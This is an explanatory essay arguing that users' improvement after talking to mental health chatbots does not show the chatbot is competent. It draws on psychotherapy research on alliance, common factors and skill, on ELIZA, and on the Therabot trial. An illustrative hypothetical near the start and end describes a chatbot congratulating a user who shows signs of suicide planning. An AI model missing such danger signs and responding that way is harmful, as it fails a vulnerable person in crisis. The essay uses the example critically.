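# Why benefit from a mental health chatbot does not show that it is competent

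## The claim and the terms it depends on

A mental health chatbot is a computer program that converses with people, usually in writing, about low mood, anxiety and other psychological difficulties. Companies and universities have built some of these programs for this purpose, while others, most notably ChatGPT, are general assistants that people also use for it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that one in ten use chatbots for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* breaks this down by age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over. Shares are higher when researchers count only people who already use generative AI and ask about any kind of help with mental health. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel,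 2026) reported that nearly a third of these users turn to AI for such help, as do almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

Suppose a man with depression talks to a mental health chatbot most evenings for three weeks. His score on a standard depression questionnaire falls from 16 to 9, he sleeps better, and he credits the chatbot. Meanwhile, another user tells it that she has given away her cat and paid her rent up to Friday, and that nobody will need to worry about her after that. The chatbot congratulates her on getting organised, a reply that no one could have predicted from the man's score.

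His recovery does not show that the chatbot is competent. Getting from users' improvement to that conclusion takes two further claims, first that the chatbot caused the improvement, and then that it is competent and would respond well in an emergency. A well-designed trial can support the first claim, but it gives much weaker support to the second, because people can improve for reasons that have little to do with the chatbot's competence.

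The simplest explanation for improvement is the passage of time. People tend to look for help when they feel at their worst, and many would feel somewhat better three weeks later whatever they did. Attention also helps, since a nightly appointment, even with software, gives the evening some structure and interrupts brooding. People who expect help often feel better for expecting it. Disclosure, or putting into words something one has told nobody, can bring relief whoever or whatever receives it, and rapport with a friendly, accepting partner can ease loneliness for a while. None of this requires the program to judge the person's situation correctly. A diary can provide some of the same benefits, even though it cannot assess suicide risk.

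Improvement is still some evidence of competence. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a warm but incompetent chatbot would produce the same result. Suppose, for illustration, that a trial of a competent chatbot would find improvement nine times in ten, and a trial of a warm but incompetent one eight times in ten. Someone who initially thought competence and incompetence equally likely should then, after a positive trial, put the chance of competence at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. The evidence is weak whenever the two rates are close.

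An average improvement can conceal a chatbot's failure in an emergency. Suppose 200 users' symptom scores each fall by 5 points. Replacing one of them with a person in crisis whom the chatbot fails, and whose score rises by 10, changes the average fall from 5 points to 4.93, a difference that no trial of ordinary size would detect. Equally, failing a person in crisis does not show that a chatbot has no benefit, because it may still do a good deal for the many users who are not in crisis.

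### Benefit, competence and understanding

Conversational benefit is an improvement in a user's symptoms, mood or well-being that follows from talking with a chatbot. Competence is the chatbot's ability to assess a person's situation, choose and apply a fitting response, and recognise and handle danger. Crisis handling is the part of competence that covers noticing signs of suicide risk, psychosis or other danger, responding safely, and connecting the person to help.

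Psychotherapy researchers often use the word "competence" more narrowly. *Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training* defines it as the knowledge and skill to deliver a treatment well enough for it to have its expected effects, and counts assessing patients and selecting treatments as separate abilities. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* distinguishes adherence, or whether the therapist delivers the treatment as intended, from how skilfully they deliver it. A chatbot could deliver a textbook exercise skilfully and as intended to someone who should be in an emergency department.

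Functional understanding means keeping track of facts about the user and responding differently when those facts change. If a user mentions on Monday that her sister has died, and on Thursday asks for help planning a family dinner, a system with functional understanding does not count the sister among the guests. The term does not imply that the system feels anything.

### Alliance, common factors and technique

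The therapeutic alliance is the bond between client and therapist, together with their agreement on goals and tasks. A client and therapist who like and trust each other have the bond. If both want the client back at work by spring, they share a goal, and if both think a daily record of panic attacks is a sensible way to get there, they agree on a task. Researchers usually measure the alliance with a questionnaire, which the client often fills in. A chatbot user's answers to such a questionnaire record how well the user felt understood, but do not show whether the program assessed the user's situation correctly.

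The alliance is one of the common factors (also called nonspecific factors), which most therapies share. Others are empathy, the expectation of getting better and a credible explanation of what is wrong. A specific technique belongs to one kind of therapy. For example, cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on habits of thought and behaviour, involves testing beliefs against the evidence. *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy* (Herbener and Damholdt, 2025) takes no position on whether common factors or specific techniques matter more. It reports that the relationship and positive expectations are the strongest known predictors of outcome, with a moderate association for the alliance. It also notes that few studies establish that either one causes improvement.

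Herbener and Damholdt also give a reason to doubt that common factors work as well when they come from a chatbot. A therapist's warmth may help because the client takes it as a sign that another person has got to know them and likes them. Clients who know that a chatbot has no such opinion of them may get less from the same words, which Herbener and Damholdt call the genuineness gap. They also describe a credibility gap, in which clients may expect less of software because it lacks the social standing of a health professional. If both gaps are large, rapport and expectation explain less of the benefit from chatbots than they would with a human therapist. But Herbener and Damholdt offer this as a hypothesis to test, and they acknowledge that people differ widely in how much of a mind they see in a machine.

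### Measures and comparison groups

Two short self-report questionnaires come up throughout this field. The PHQ-9 lists nine symptoms of depression, and the person marks how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*, a paper on a Swedish trial, gives cut-offs of 5 for mild symptoms, 10 for moderate, 15 for moderately severe and 20 for severe, and gives 5 points as a suggested threshold for a clinically relevant change. The man who went from 16 to 9 moved from moderately severe to mild, and his 7-point drop exceeds the suggested threshold. The GAD-7 works the same way for anxiety, with seven items and a total between 0 and 21, so someone who marks "several days" (1 point) on every item scores 7.

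The last PHQ-9 item covers thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. Because the total is the sum of all nine items, it can fall by 7 points while the last item rises from 0 to 1, and a reader who sees only the totals will miss that rise.

A falling score means little without a comparison group. People in a waiting-list control get nothing during the trial and are offered treatment afterwards. People in an active control get another activity, such as a different program or a workbook. For example, three groups might all start at 15 on the PHQ-9, and a month later the chatbot group might average 10, the waiting list 13 and the workbook group 11.

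- Against the waiting list, the chatbot is 3 points ahead. The comparison removes the 2 points that came with time alone, but attention, expectation, disclosure and rapport are all still mixed into the 3.
- Against the workbook, the chatbot is 1 point ahead, because a workbook also occupies people and gives them reason to expect help.

The effect size d expresses such a gap in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the chatbot's d is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 against the waiting list and 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 against the workbook. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so the effect of the same chatbot on the same users can look above medium or small, depending on the comparison group.

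The correlation r describes how closely two quantities move together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Suppose half of a clinic's clients report a strong alliance with their therapist, and half of all its clients recover. An r of 0.3 then means that 65 in 100 clients with a strong alliance recover, compared with 35 in 100 with a weak one. For two groups of equal size, d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²), so an r of 0.3 corresponds to a d of about 0.63. A correlation does not show the direction of cause, since clients may warm to their therapist because they are already recovering.

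### Three kinds of chatbot

Rule-based chatbots use keywords, menus or a decision tree to select from replies and templates that people wrote in advance. Woebot, one of the best-known mental health apps, worked mainly this way. Purpose-built generative chatbots write new sentences with a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Their developers have trained or instructed that model for mental health support. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT use the same technology, but *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* points out that they were not designed specifically for counselling.

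It is not always clear what counts as a mental health chatbot. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* cites a 2024 analysis of OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish their own chatbots. Many of these were advertised as offering emotional support. Such a chatbot may be little more than a general-purpose model with a page of added instructions.

Rule-based and generative chatbots can fail in different ways. The writers of a rule-based chatbot can check all of its replies and templates beforehand, but if a user hints at suicide in words they did not foresee, the program has no rule for it. A generative chatbot may well pick up the hint, but it may also produce a reply that no clinician would have approved. Good trial results for a rule-based app are therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT, and so are good results for a generative chatbot that researchers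 supervised closely.

### ELIZA

ELIZA, the most famous rule-based chatbot and one of the oldest, held typed conversations in English. Weizenbaum wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Weizenbaum, 1966). Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist in the style of the psychologist Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking.

ELIZA scanned each sentence from left to right for keywords and worked on the one with the highest rank. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I", so the reply is a question about who in particular the user has in mind. Each keyword had decomposition rules, which split the sentence into pieces, and reassembly rules, which built the reply. For example, the decomposition pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words, splits "It seems that you hate me" into "it seems that", "you", "hate" and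 "me". The reassembly rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) then puts the third piece into a stock phrase to give "What makes you think I hate you". The rules don't use the meaning of "hate" and would process any other verb in the same way.

If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA printed a filler such as "Please go on", or sometimes a line it had made and stored from an earlier sentence containing "my". Weizenbaum's published sample conversation ends with one of these stored lines. The user says that her boyfriend made her come here, moves on to her father, and finally types "Bullies". ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. This looks like the most perceptive remark in the conversation, as if a therapist had connected two topics, but ELIZA printed it because "Bullies" contained no keyword.

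Weizenbaum had his program play a therapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming strange. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. The patient supplies the insight and background knowledge, credits the therapist with them, and still feels heard.

Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that knowing you are talking to a machine does not reliably spoil the experience. Berry, in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes Weizenbaum's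 later verdict that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

Weizenbaum concluded that it is easy to create an illusion of understanding, and with it perhaps an illusion of judgement that deserves trust. "A certain danger lurks there," he wrote. He proposed judging understanding by whether the listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears, rather than by whether it can keep the conversation going. If a man mentions that he is unmarried and later speaks of his wife, the listener should infer that he may be widowed or divorced. ELIZA could not do this because it discarded nearly everything people typed. It also hid its misunderstandings, which Weizenbaum thought a useful system would have to reveal.

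In the 1967 paper, Weizenbaum added that nobody understands anyone completely, and that people settle for understanding that is good enough for their purpose. This is close to functional understanding. A listener can get by with a vague understanding of the plot of a film someone enjoyed, but not of a remark about saving up pills. By 1976 his objection had become a moral one. In the passage that Berry quotes, he grants that computers might sometimes reach correct psychiatric decisions, but holds that people still ought not to give them the task, because the decisions would rest on a basis that no human being should accept. That objection would stand however well a computer performed, so tests of competence do not bear on it.

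ELIZA is limited evidence about today's chatbots. Weizenbaum recorded how people reacted to it but did not measure whether their symptoms changed, although researchers much later used ELIZA as the comparison program in a chatbot trial. A current language model can also keep track of a long conversation, and would have little trouble noticing the contradiction if a user said he was unmarried and then mentioned his wife. But some users felt understood by ELIZA even though it did not understand them, so feeling understood by a much better program does not establish whether that program understands its users.

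## What studies of human psychotherapy found about alliance, technique and skill

Psychotherapy researchers have long studied how much a client's improvement shows about a helper's competence. Decades of studies have found that the two are only loosely connected, and researchers still disagree about why. Recovery among a chatbot's users would be good evidence that the chatbot was skilled if clients recovered only with skilled therapists.

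### The Dodo bird verdict

In 1936 the psychologist Saul Rosenzweig observed that very different therapies seemed to have similar results, and suggested that they probably worked through what they had in common. Psychologists now call the claim that all therapies work about equally well the Dodo bird verdict, after a scene Rosenzweig borrowed from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, in which the Dodo ends a race by announcing that everybody has won and all must have prizes. In *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes*, Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019) trace the idea of common factors from Rosenzweig to Jerome Frank's *Persuasion and Healing* (1961). Frank argued that every therapy offers a working relationship, an explanation that makes the treatment credible, a structured set of procedures or rituals, and a healing setting.

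The best-developed modern version is the contextual model of the psychologist Bruce Wampold. He contrasts it with the medical model, on which a therapy works roughly as an antibiotic does, because its technique repairs a particular fault. In the contextual model, client and therapist first form a basic bond, and therapy then helps through three pathways:

- The real relationship is a genuine personal connection with someone caring and empathic. It may be healing in itself, especially for people whose other relationships are poor.
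- Expectation grows out of an explanation of what is wrong and what the client can do about it, which gives the client hope.
- Specific ingredients, meaning the techniques of the particular therapy, strengthen that expectation and also get the client to do something healthy.

Both models include technique, but they disagree about how it helps. Suppose a man stopped seeing his friends when he became depressed, and his CBT therapist gets him to plan two outings a week. On the medical model, the outings help because they correct the pattern of avoidance that keeps him depressed. On the contextual model, they help because he finds the therapist's explanation convincing and because seeing people is good for him. If so, a therapist of another school who persuaded him to make up with his brother might have helped him as much.

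Blease and Kelley (2018), in *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions*, point out that the common factors need some credible technique to work through, even if no particular technique is essential. A therapist therefore could not necessarily manage on warmth alone. Without a technique, the client would have no treatment to expect results from and no tasks to agree on with the therapist.

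The evidence on whether the verdict is true is mixed. Wampold, Mondin and colleagues (1997) pooled comparisons between bona fide therapies, meaning treatments based on psychological principles, delivered by trained therapists and offered by their supporters as serious options. They found no significant difference. Later meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) of particular therapies, which Cuijpers and colleagues described, found some differences. CBT did only 0.10 standard deviations better than supportive therapy for depression across 16 comparisons, a difference that chance could explain. But eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing, a treatment for trauma, outperformed CBT by 0.43 standard deviations for post-traumatic stress disorder. For social anxiety, CBT outperformed psychodynamic therapy, which explores a client's inner conflicts and relationships, by 0.56. For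 psychotic disorders, befriending, which offers friendly company, did worse than other therapies by 0.37.

Defenders of the verdict reply that many of the therapies that did worse were not tested fairly. Flückiger, Willutzki and colleagues (2024), in *Psychotherapy Works*, give examples of comparison treatments from which researchers had removed anything likely to help. In one trial of treatments for anxiety, therapists in the comparison group could not offer direct suggestions, advice or ways of coping. Cuijpers and colleagues also cite a review of 29 meta-analyses that found a correlation of 0.26 between a researcher's preference for a therapy and that therapy's success.

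Supporters of a therapy that does worse in a trial can nearly always argue that the comparison was unfair, as Wampold and colleagues themselves noted. In one trial they describe, 3% of couples had divorced four years after insight-oriented therapy, compared with 38% after behavioural therapy. A critic answered that the manual for the insight-oriented therapy had allowed therapists to use sensitive, nonspecific responses that were missing from the behavioural manual. However, unfair comparisons cannot account for every difference. Cuijpers and colleagues observe that CBT and eye movement desensitisation are both bona fide therapies, but one did better than the other.

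The trials are also too small to settle the matter. Cuijpers and colleagues take a d of 0.24 as a rough threshold for a difference that matters to patients with depression, and calculate that a trial needs 548 patients to detect it. The 46 trials that compared CBT for depression with another therapy had an average of 52 patients, enough to detect only a difference of about 0.79. Most of these trials would have missed a moderate advantage for either side, so a long list of ties is roughly what we should expect whether or not the therapies are equal. *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel*, a doctoral thesis (Sanders, 2026), still describes the verdict as controversial.

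Even if two therapies worked equally well, that would not show that common factors produce the benefit. Depression affects how people think, what they do and how they get on with others, and a change in one of these can spread to the rest. A therapy that teaches someone to question the thought that everyone dislikes her may lead her to start accepting invitations, and a therapy that gets her to accept invitations may weaken that thought. The two therapies could therefore reach the same result even though each depends on its own technique.

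### How closely alliance and skill track improvement

Researchers have also looked for the active ingredient by measuring a candidate in many therapies and checking whether clients who got more of it improved more. The alliance is by far the most studied candidate. A 2018 meta-analysis by Flückiger and three colleagues, which *Psychotherapy Works* summarises, combined 295 studies of more than 30,000 psychotherapies, some of them conducted over the internet. Most of the studies measured the alliance once during therapy and compared it with the outcome at the end. The correlation was 0.278 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299).

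Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one quantity that the other accounts for. Here, 0.278 squared is 0.077, so the alliance accounts for about 8% of the variance in outcomes. If clients' PHQ-9 scores at the end of therapy have a standard deviation of 5 points, the variance is 5 squared, or 25. Knowing every client's alliance score would reduce that to about 23, and the typical error in predicting a client's final score would shrink from 5 points to 4.8. The alliance is therefore a weak predictor of how any one client will do.

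The same correlation can also look substantial. *Improving treatment outcomes for adolescents with borderline personality disorder* notes that it corresponds to a d of 0.58. It is also close to the 0.3 in the earlier clinic example, where 65 in 100 clients with a strong alliance recovered, compared with 35 in 100 with a weak one. A clinic manager would care about that difference if the alliance caused it. Both descriptions of the correlation are accurate, and much of the disagreement over whether the alliance is important comes from choosing one of them.

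Researchers have studied skill less than the alliance, and their results vary more. They usually have observers rate recordings for adherence to the treatment and for competence in the narrow sense. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, found average correlations with outcome close to zero. One possible explanation they gave was that adherence and competence play little part in symptom change, but they warned that the averages needed caution because results differed so much between studies. Later meta-analyses found stronger correlations, at least for CBT. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* reviews them and is the source of most of the figures below. The figures for children and adolescents come from Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), whose *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship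 between adherence, competence and outcome* covered 35 studies.

| Measured in the therapy | Therapies and clients | Correlation with outcome (r) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | Adult therapies of all kinds | 0.28 | 8% |
| Alliance | CBT, various disorders | 0.20 | 4% |
| Competence | CBT for depression | 0.38 | 14% |
| Competence | CBT, mixed disorders | 0.24 | 6% |
| Competence | Various therapies | 0.03 to 0.17 | 0.1% to 3% |
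| Adherence | Children and adolescents | 0.10 | 0.9% |
| Competence | Children and adolescents | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.1% |

In CBT for depression, the therapist's competence correlates more strongly with outcome than the alliance does in any row of the table. This does not fit the common summary of the literature, that the relationship matters and technique does not. It also does not show that competence matters more than the alliance, because easy patients could inflate the correlation. Observers usually rate competence from sessions with real patients, and a therapist can more easily run a model session with a patient who arrives on time, has done her homework and wants to talk about it. That patient would probably have done well anyway.

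*Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, a Swedish study, avoided this problem by having 29 therapists treat a "standardised patient" in a role-play, so that they all faced the same case. Of these therapists, 23 then treated 85 real patients with depression or anxiety disorders, who improved a great deal, with effect sizes between 0.80 and 1.36 from before to after treatment. The therapists' role-play scores did not predict which patients improved more, but with only 23 therapists, the study could easily have missed even a true correlation of 0.38.

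Cuijpers and colleagues point out that a popular pie chart of what contributes to recovery was based on rough impressions from the literature, with no data behind its percentages. The chart, which Lambert published in 1992, attributes 40% of improvement to events outside therapy, 30% to common factors, 15% to placebo effects and 15% to specific techniques. A later meta-analysis by Cuijpers and colleagues produced similar shares, with 33% for outside influences (including placebo effects), 50% for common factors and 17% for specific techniques. They do not trust those figures either, because most of the underlying trials had a considerable risk of bias and researchers' loyalties had influenced the results.

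### Why a weak correlation does not make skill unnecessary

Nearly all of these studies compare trained therapists with other trained therapists. In the Swedish study, every therapist had the equivalent of a year's full-time training in CBT, and all but two were already licensed psychologists. On the role-play, 76% of the therapists passed the competence threshold. Collyer and colleagues mention the same problem in research on therapy with children and adolescents, where observers seldom rate competence as low.

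Statisticians call this restricted range. A quantity that hardly varies within a group cannot correlate strongly with anything there, however much it matters elsewhere. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Every extra 10 points on a skill scale make a client improve by 1 point more, while everything else in the client's life adds random variation with a standard deviation of 5 points.

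- In a very mixed group of helpers, from total beginners to experts, skill might have a standard deviation of 30. Differences in skill then contribute a standard deviation of 3 points to improvement. The correlation between skill and improvement is 3 ÷ √(3² + 5²), or about 0.51.
- Among the therapists in a trial, who have all passed the same courses, the standard deviation of skill might be 6. Skill then contributes only 0.6 points. The correlation is 0.6 ÷ √(0.6² + 5²), or about 0.12.

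Ten more points of skill benefit a client equally in both groups. The correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.12, and the share of variance explained from 26% to about 1%, only because the trial excluded unskilled therapists.

Skill might also matter only up to a point. Collyer and colleagues cite a review of prevention programmes and other interventions suggesting that results improve until staff deliver around 60% to 80% of what the programme prescribes, with little gain after that. If psychotherapy works in the same way, studies of therapists who are all above the threshold will find no such improvement. Rigid adherence may even do harm, since some studies have found that therapists who stuck closely to the manual despite a poor alliance had worse results.

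Restricted range is a reason to doubt that skill is unimportant, without showing that it matters. Researchers could have found a weak correlation among trained therapists whether or not skill affects outcomes. To find out whether it does, they need to study helpers who differ much more in skill.

### Professors and lay helpers

In 1979 Strupp and Hadley reported a study with that wider range, comparing professional therapists with warm college professors who were not therapists. Both groups offered a limited course of therapy. Strupp and Hadley expected the professionals' technical skill to produce better outcomes, but on average their clients did no better than the professors'. Further analyses suggested a different interpretation of the result, and a later article set out to correct misunderstandings that the study had created. Even with equal averages, the professionals could have done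 much better with some clients and much worse with others.

Other studies had results similar to the one with the professors. *On the relationship between therapist experience and psychotherapy outcome*, an older review, describes Durlak's evaluation, also from 1979, of more than 40 studies that directly compared professionals with "paraprofessionals". These were helpers without the traditional graduate training, often college students. Durlak concluded that the paraprofessionals' clients did at least as well as the professionals' clients, regardless of the quality of the study's design.

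This is the most direct evidence against the importance of professional skill, and restricted range does not explain it. If graduate training made a large difference to the average client, comparisons of helpers with and without that training should have shown it. A reasonable reading is that for many people with common problems, a sympathetic and sensible helper with modest preparation does about as much good, on average, as a professional.

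These comparisons have limits, though. Small studies can miss a real difference, as the trials of one therapy against another show. Lay helpers in research projects have also often had some training and supervision for the job, even without a graduate degree. And the professors and students had a lifetime of experience with other people. They could tell whether someone was joking, exhausted or frightened, and they knew roughly what was normal in a family or a workplace. Researchers did not need to measure these abilities, because every helper in both groups had them.

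### Taking techniques out

Component studies test technique by experiment. In a dismantling study, researchers randomly assign some clients to a complete therapy and others to the same therapy with one part missing. For example, one group might receive full CBT for depression while the other receives everything except the exercises in questioning negative thoughts. *Where are the specific ingredients*, a 2001 meta-analysis by Ahn and Wampold, explains that both groups have a therapist, an explanation and a reason for hope, so if the reduced therapy does worse, the missing part must have mattered. An additive study instead adds a part to an existing therapy.

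Ahn and Wampold combined 27 studies that compared therapies with and without a particular component, and found no significant difference. Cuijpers and colleagues describe two later meta-analyses. One, of 66 studies, also found no loss from removing a component, but found a small gain from adding one. The other, of 16 studies of depression, found that the complete treatments did better, with an effect size of 0.21.

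Here too, the main weakness is that the studies were small. Cuijpers and colleagues report that all but one of the 16 depression studies had at most 19% of the participants needed to detect the effect of a component, and 16 of the 22 comparisons had less than 10%. The exception, a trial that added training in regulating emotions to CBT, found a benefit. Three studies also found that behavioural activation, in which clients plan rewarding activities, had better results than work on thoughts alone. Only one of the 16 studies had a low risk of bias.

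Averaging over components can also hide differences between them. Some parts of a therapy may be essential while others have no effect, so the average effect of removing a part could be near zero even if one part mattered a great deal. The component studies therefore cannot establish that techniques are interchangeable, although they do make it unlikely that every technique in the manuals is indispensable.

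McAleavey and Castonguay (2015) think that choosing between common and specific factors is a false choice. They think the two most likely work together, though one sometimes weakens the other, and that researchers would learn more by studying how they interact. For example, a client who trusts her therapist may be willing to ride in a lift for the first time in years, and the successful ride may make her trust the therapist more. Her recovery then can't be divided into percentages due to each factor.

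### Does the alliance cause improvement?

Cuijpers and colleagues are most critical of treating correlations as proof. The link between alliance and outcome, which supporters of common factors often present as strong evidence, may exist because recovery improves the alliance rather than the other way round, or because a third factor produces both. For example, someone who makes friends easily will probably get on with a therapist, and will also have more people around to help with recovery.

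Cuijpers and colleagues require several kinds of evidence together to show that something in therapy causes recovery. The supposed cause should change before the symptoms do, and more of it should bring more improvement. Researchers should also rule out third factors, manipulate the supposed cause in experiments and have a convincing theory of how it works. In their judgement, no common or specific factor had met this standard by 2019. They likened the field to five decades of pilot work, with many studies of the easy questions and few of the hard ones.

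Supporters of the alliance can answer part of this. Flückiger and colleagues cite 66 studies that reported the correlation between alliance and outcome both with and without adjustment for what clients were like at the start. The adjustment reduced it only from 0.25 to 0.22, so the initial characteristics that researchers had measured explained little of it. An analysis of individual patients from 17 studies found influence in both directions early in therapy, with a better alliance predicting fewer symptoms at the next sessions and fewer symptoms predicting a better alliance. There is also evidence that therapists who form better alliances on average have somewhat better results, and one likeable client is unlikely to explain a pattern in therapists' averages.

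These findings make it less likely that the alliance is merely a by-product of recovery, but they do not rule out an unmeasured third factor. Cuijpers and colleagues make the same point about similar studies that tracked changes over time. They suggest an experiment in which therapists would try to strengthen the alliance with one randomly chosen group of clients and keep it steady with another, though they admit that such a trial would raise ethical difficulties.

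Goldsmith, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful*, tried to identify the cause without that experiment. They reanalysed a British trial that had randomly assigned 308 people in a first or second acute episode of psychosis to routine care alone, routine care with CBT, or routine care with supportive counselling. The two therapies ran weekly for six weeks, with two later booster sessions. Patients rated the alliance at the fourth session, on a scale from 0 to 7. After 18 months, psychiatrists who did not know which treatment each patient had received assessed everyone's symptoms. Both therapy groups scored about 6 points better on the symptom scale than the group with routine care alone, and CBT did not do significantly better than counselling.

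Patients who were going to recover anyway might also have been the ones who got on with their therapists. To separate this possibility from an effect of the alliance itself, Goldsmith and colleagues used an instrumental-variable analysis, which relies on random assignment. Suppose people who left school early tend to form weaker alliances. The group without therapy shows how early school-leavers fare in any case. If they fall further behind other patients in the therapy groups than in the group without therapy, something about the therapy must explain the extra gap, and the analysis attributes it to the alliance and the number of sessions. The real analysis used years of education, the severity of symptoms at the start, how long the psychosis had gone untreated, and the treatment centre.

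Goldsmith and colleagues estimated that therapy helped patients who had a good alliance with their therapist and harmed those who had a bad one. Each additional session reduced the estimated symptom score by about 3 points with the best possible alliance and raised it by 7 to 8 points with the worst possible alliance. They concluded that therapists should not persist with an unwilling client when the alliance is poor.

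The two estimates are less certain than they seem. They are the ends of a straight line fitted across the whole alliance scale, and the margin of error for the harmful end runs from 1 point to more than 14. The line implies that sessions start to help only when the alliance reaches about 5 out of 7, so even a middling relationship would do harm. Alliance scores were missing for 45% of the treated patients. The method also assumes that education and the other characteristics alter the effect of therapy only through the alliance and the number of sessions. If better-educated patients learned the techniques faster, the analysis would wrongly attribute that benefit to the alliance. Even so, this is better evidence of cause than a plain correlation, and it gives reason to think that a therapy with a good average result can make some people worse.

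### What carries over to chatbots

Research on human therapists makes it quite plausible that a chatbot could help people without having a clinician's skill. Two of the three pathways in the contextual model need little more than well-chosen words. A chatbot can raise a user's hopes by explaining convincingly why avoiding people deepens depression, and it can persuade the user to go for a walk, which does the same good whoever suggests it. The success of professors and college students also suggests that helping people may not require a clinician's skill.

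The real relationship carries over less easily to a chatbot, because the definition Wampold adopts requires each person to be genuine with the other and to see the other as they are, and it is doubtful that a program can do either. *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy*, which considers AI in terms of the common factors, describes the start of therapy as a meeting of two strangers in which the patient decides whether the therapist is trustworthy. A chatbot's user has to make the same decision without the usual grounds for trusting a therapist, such as a licence and years of supervised practice. If Herbener and Damholdt are right about the genuineness gap, the chatbot's warmth will have less effect on users who know it comes from a program.

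Researchers have since given alliance questionnaires to chatbot users, but the correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome comes from therapy with human therapists and may not be the same for chatbots. Even in human therapy, it leaves 92% of the variance in outcome unexplained. A high alliance score also does not guarantee safety, because people have sometimes liked interventions that harmed them.

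Users' own explanations of why they improved also call for caution. Blease and Kelley had 507 American adults who had never had psychotherapy read about a depressed person whose doctor recommended CBT. Those who also read a passage about common factors rated empathy and positive regard as more important to the outcome, and CBT techniques as less important, than those who read a standard description of CBT. If one passage can change people's views of how therapy works, a user who credits a chatbot's understanding or its exercises may be repeating what they read in the app's description.

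The weak correlations between skill and outcome in human therapists do not show that competence is unimportant in chatbots, because the people in these studies all had some minimum competence from professional training or at least ordinary adult experience. A college professor with no clinical training would probably have worried about the woman who had given away her cat and paid her rent up to Friday. A chatbot might explain CBT as well as a textbook and still congratulate her. Hardly any human helpers combine such knowledge with such poor judgment, so these studies never tested that combination.

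The Swedish role-plays tested only how skilfully therapists delivered CBT, whereas a chatbot also has to work out whether the person needs CBT. A separate clinician had typically assessed, diagnosed and referred each patient, and the study excluded anyone with acute suicidal thoughts. Its finding that more skilful therapists did not have better results therefore applies to patients whom someone else had already judged suitable for treatment. Most people who open a chatbot late at night have had no such assessment, and if one of them is in danger, the chatbot may be the only one able to notice.

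## Chatbot trials with a waiting list as the control

For someone who cannot get a therapist, the alternative to a chatbot is often nothing. A trial with a waiting list is a good way to find out whether the chatbot is better than nothing. Researchers assign people at random, so the two groups should differ only in what they receive. If the chatbot group is doing better at the end, that shows that access to the chatbot helps people like those who enrolled, on average.

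People given the chatbot usually get a whole package, which can include daily reminders, exercises, a journal and staff who read the messages. A trial that compares them with people on a waiting list cannot show which part helped. It also cannot show how the chatbot would respond to people the researchers excluded.

Most earlier trials tested scripted programs, such as the version of Woebot in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017). Two later trials compared the generative chatbots Therabot and Kai with a waiting list and found clear benefits.

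### Therabot

Researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States have been developing Therabot since 2019. They further trained a large language model on therapy dialogues that experts had prepared, drawing on methods from CBT. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published a trial of it in 2025. According to a summary by CTBH, the Dartmouth research centre where Heinz and Jacobson work, they recruited 210 adults through a national advertising campaign on Meta's platforms. The participants had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers sorted them into these three groups, then randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

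Both groups improved, and the Therabot group improved more. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a critical appraisal of the trial, reports that after four weeks PHQ-9 scores had fallen by an average of 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list. After eight weeks the average falls were 7.93 and 4.22. Therabot's advantage was 3.5 points at four weeks and 3.7 at eight. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the advantage was about 0.6 standard deviations.

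For anxiety, the effect size was 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight. For concerns about weight, it was 0.82 and then 0.63. Most of these count as large effects, but the diagnostic groups were small and the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for weight concerns at eight weeks runs from 0.07 to 1.18, or from almost no effect to a very large one. The groups also overlapped, so one person's recovery could contribute to two or three of the results. Of the 210 participants, 142 had depression at the start, 116 had generalised anxiety and 89 were at risk of an eating disorder.

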